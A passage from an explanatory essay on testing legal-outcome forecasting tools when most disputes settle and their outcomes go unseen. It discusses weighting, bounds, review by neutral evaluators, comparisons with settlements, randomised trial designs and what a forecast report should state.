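| Weak | 6 | 2% | 50 | 300 |

If each type wins at its true rate, claimants win 52% of the judgments before weighting and 58% after, which is the correct figure for all 1,000 disputes. Weighting also improves the tool's Brier score from 0.22 to 0.12, the score it would have had if courts had decided all the disputes.

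But the estimate for 500 claims now depends on only ten judgments. One unexpected defeat among them lowers the estimated win rate for strong claims by ten percentage points and the overall rate by five. The 96 weighted judgments give only about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones, by a standard rule of thumb.

Hidden facts are a bigger problem. If the ten strong claims in court have hidden flaws and only seven win, as in the earlier example, weighting treats the 490 settled claims as though they had the same flaws. The weighted estimate of the overall win rate is then 48%, slightly further from the true rate of 58% than the unweighted estimate of about 50%.

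Weighting therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that, among disputes that look alike on the record, those that reach court are no stronger or weaker than those that settle. The second is that every kind of dispute has some chance of reaching court. An insurer that settles every claim its software rates above 60% breaks the second assumption, because those claims produce no judgments to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both assumptions to get a single estimate. It gives only a range when the people who decide which outcomes become visible know things that the record leaves out.

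*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. Such methods can still work if one of the two models is wrong, but they cannot correct for a fact that nobody recorded.

Reporting a range is often more honest than reporting a single figure. With no assumptions about the 904 settled disputes, the overall win rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If a researcher can justify assuming that 70% to 95% of the settled strong claims would have won, and weights the other two types as before, the range narrows to 48% to 60%.

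*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on visible outcomes can produce a model as far from the right one as the available choices allow, even if the forecasts influence nobody. The paper instead assumes limits like these and trains the model to do well in the worst case within them. In experiments on lending, this model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome. The guarantee holds only if the chosen limits contain the truth.

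*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank missing outcomes by how much each would reduce the uncertainty relative to its cost. In the example, the settled strong claims come first because they account for the whole gap between 48% and 60%.

### Asking neutral evaluators

Retired judges or experienced lawyers could read the files from a sample of the settled strong claims and say who would have won. In the malpractice study discussed earlier, *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims in an average of 1.6 hours each. At that rate, three evaluators would need about 480 hours in total to each review 100 claims. If they decided as judges would, the standard error of the win rate would be about three percentage points, compared with more than nine for the ten judgments.

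Evaluators who use an insurer's own file may also see facts that never reached the court, such as the damaging email. That would solve part of the problem that makes weighting fail, though the file won't contain what only the claimant knew.

The weakness of this method is that evaluators disagree. Second reviewers checked a tenth of Studdert and colleagues' files. Agreement on whether there had been an error had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.80 for surgery to 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, kappa was only 0.28 among 30 doctors who rated 319 cases.

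Studdert and colleagues' reviewers could also see how each claim had ended, because removing that information from the files was impractical. Insurers paid 84% of the claims in which reviewers were almost certain of an error and 19% of those with little or no evidence of one. Some of that agreement may be due to reviewers knowing the outcome. A legal study should remove the settlement and the tool's forecast from the file, because evaluators might follow them instead of judging the case themselves.

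For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts whether 1,431 patients who died after cardiac arrest might have recovered. Most had died after doctors withdrew or limited life support, and the rest from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The reviews took 1,032 hours. In 48% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%. To check the experts' judgments, the researchers repeated 34 cases and added 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The experts changed their answers little on the repeated cases and rated the recovered patients' chances highly.

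All 30 of those patients did well, so the check couldn't reveal experts who were too optimistic. A legal version could do better by including files from cases claimants won and cases they lost, with the judgments removed.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues used these expert opinions to test prediction models. Two of the models ranked patients with known outcomes equally well, with AUCs of 0.88. For patients whose outcomes nobody could know, one model's forecasts differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points and the other's by five.

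The second model, however, came close to the experts partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance, and it did worse than the first on patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score for those patients was 0.41, compared with 0.12 for the first model and about 0.22 for always forecasting the base rate. Shen and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately. Legal developers could do the same for judgments and settled files, since a single average would hide this kind of trade-off.

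### Comparing forecasts with settlement sums

Settlement sums are easier to use, where researchers can get them. One source is the closing reports that New York has required lawyers to file since 1957. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that 84% of the cases settled. A researcher could check whether claims with higher forecasts settled for more, after allowing for the size of the losses.

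Such a check can show whether a tool ranks claims sensibly, but not whether its percentages are right. According to a Cato Institute article on malpractice research, 85% to 90% of claims with strong evidence of negligence settle, compared with 40% to 65% of toss-ups, and payments in weak cases are often token amounts. Settlement amounts also depend on legal costs and bargaining power, so a single payment can be consistent with a wide range of chances of winning.

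Comparing a tool's forecasts with settlements can become circular after the tool is released. If both sides use the forecast to agree on a payment, the payment will match the forecast even if the forecast is wrong. The comparison is therefore more useful for settlements reached before the release, or by parties who didn't receive a forecast.

### Is it fair to withhold a forecast?

If a forecast could keep someone from rejecting a good offer, withholding it for research seems unfair. *When Predictions Shape Reality* raises the same concern about patients in holdout groups. One reply is that nobody knows whether the forecast helps until someone tests it. In the radiotherapy example, patients would have been better off if their doctors had never seen the model. The case for withholding the forecast gets weaker as evidence of a benefit builds up, so a trial should have a rule for stopping early.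 Withholding the forecast from only one side is harder to defend, because it could give the opponent an advantage.

Two designs avoid refusing anyone the tool outright. In a staggered introduction, every court gets the tool, but in random order, so the later courts serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. This suits a service that can't start everywhere at once, but it can't measure effects that take years to appear, because by then every court has the tool.

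In a randomised encouragement trial, anyone may use the tool, but a random group gets a reminder or help with it. Suppose encouragement raises use from 20% to 50% of disputes and the settlement rate from 40% to 43%. If encouragement affects settlement only through the forecast, the three-point rise comes from the 30% of disputes where encouragement led to use of the tool, so the forecast raised settlement among them by ten points. The reminder therefore shouldn't also recommend mediation. The trial would need about 11 times as many disputes as one that could withhold the forecast, because the difference to detect is three points instead of ten.

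### Who has run such tests?

Randomised trials in courts are rare. Sadka and colleagues cite a review that found only 50 in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them on mediation and other alternatives to court. Their experiment in Mexico City is the closest model for testing forecasts of disputes.

The closest equivalent for judges is the Dane County trial of risk scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions, as far as its authors knew. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that when the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation tended to be harsher. The random comparison was essential because the judge usually agreed with the recommendation even without seeing it.

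Researchers designed both trials with the courts' cooperation, but they didn't ask neutral evaluators to decide the settled or unseen cases in either one. Online experiments can avoid the problem of missing outcomes. In the bargaining study in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers assign what each person gets without a deal, so they can check the algorithm's predictions even for pairs who reach one. National Law Review and FantasySCOTUS recorded forecasts of Supreme Court cases before the decisions, though they published them instead of sealing them.

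### What a forecast should state

A person who receives a forecast can't run any of these tests, but the developer can report the results alongside the forecast. The bakery's owner might receive the following report. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | A 60% chance that the owner would win if a court decided the claim |
| Test cases | Sealed forecasts for 400 negligence claims in the same court, each given a chance of 55% to 65% |
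| Calibration for this type of claim | Courts decided 90 of the 400, and claimants won 52 (58%) |
| Who else sees it | The contractor's insurer uses the same tool |
| Outcomes never observed | Who would have won the 310 claims that settled; neutral evaluators read 60 of these files and found for the claimant in 41 (68%) |

The first three rows suggest that the forecast is about right. But the owner hasn't yet decided whether to settle, so all 400 claims are relevant to her. Combining the judgments with the evaluators' decisions gives a win rate of about 66%, which would raise the value of going to judgment from $45,000 to $51,000. She shouldn't rely heavily on the $6,000 difference, because the evaluators' figure is based on only 60 files and could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points.

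The fourth row matters because the developer sealed the test forecasts, but the insurer will see this one. The insurer may then settle different claims than it did before, so the 58% may no longer describe the claims that reach court. An offer close to the tool's estimate also isn't independent evidence of what the owner's claim is worth, because the insurer will have seen that estimate.
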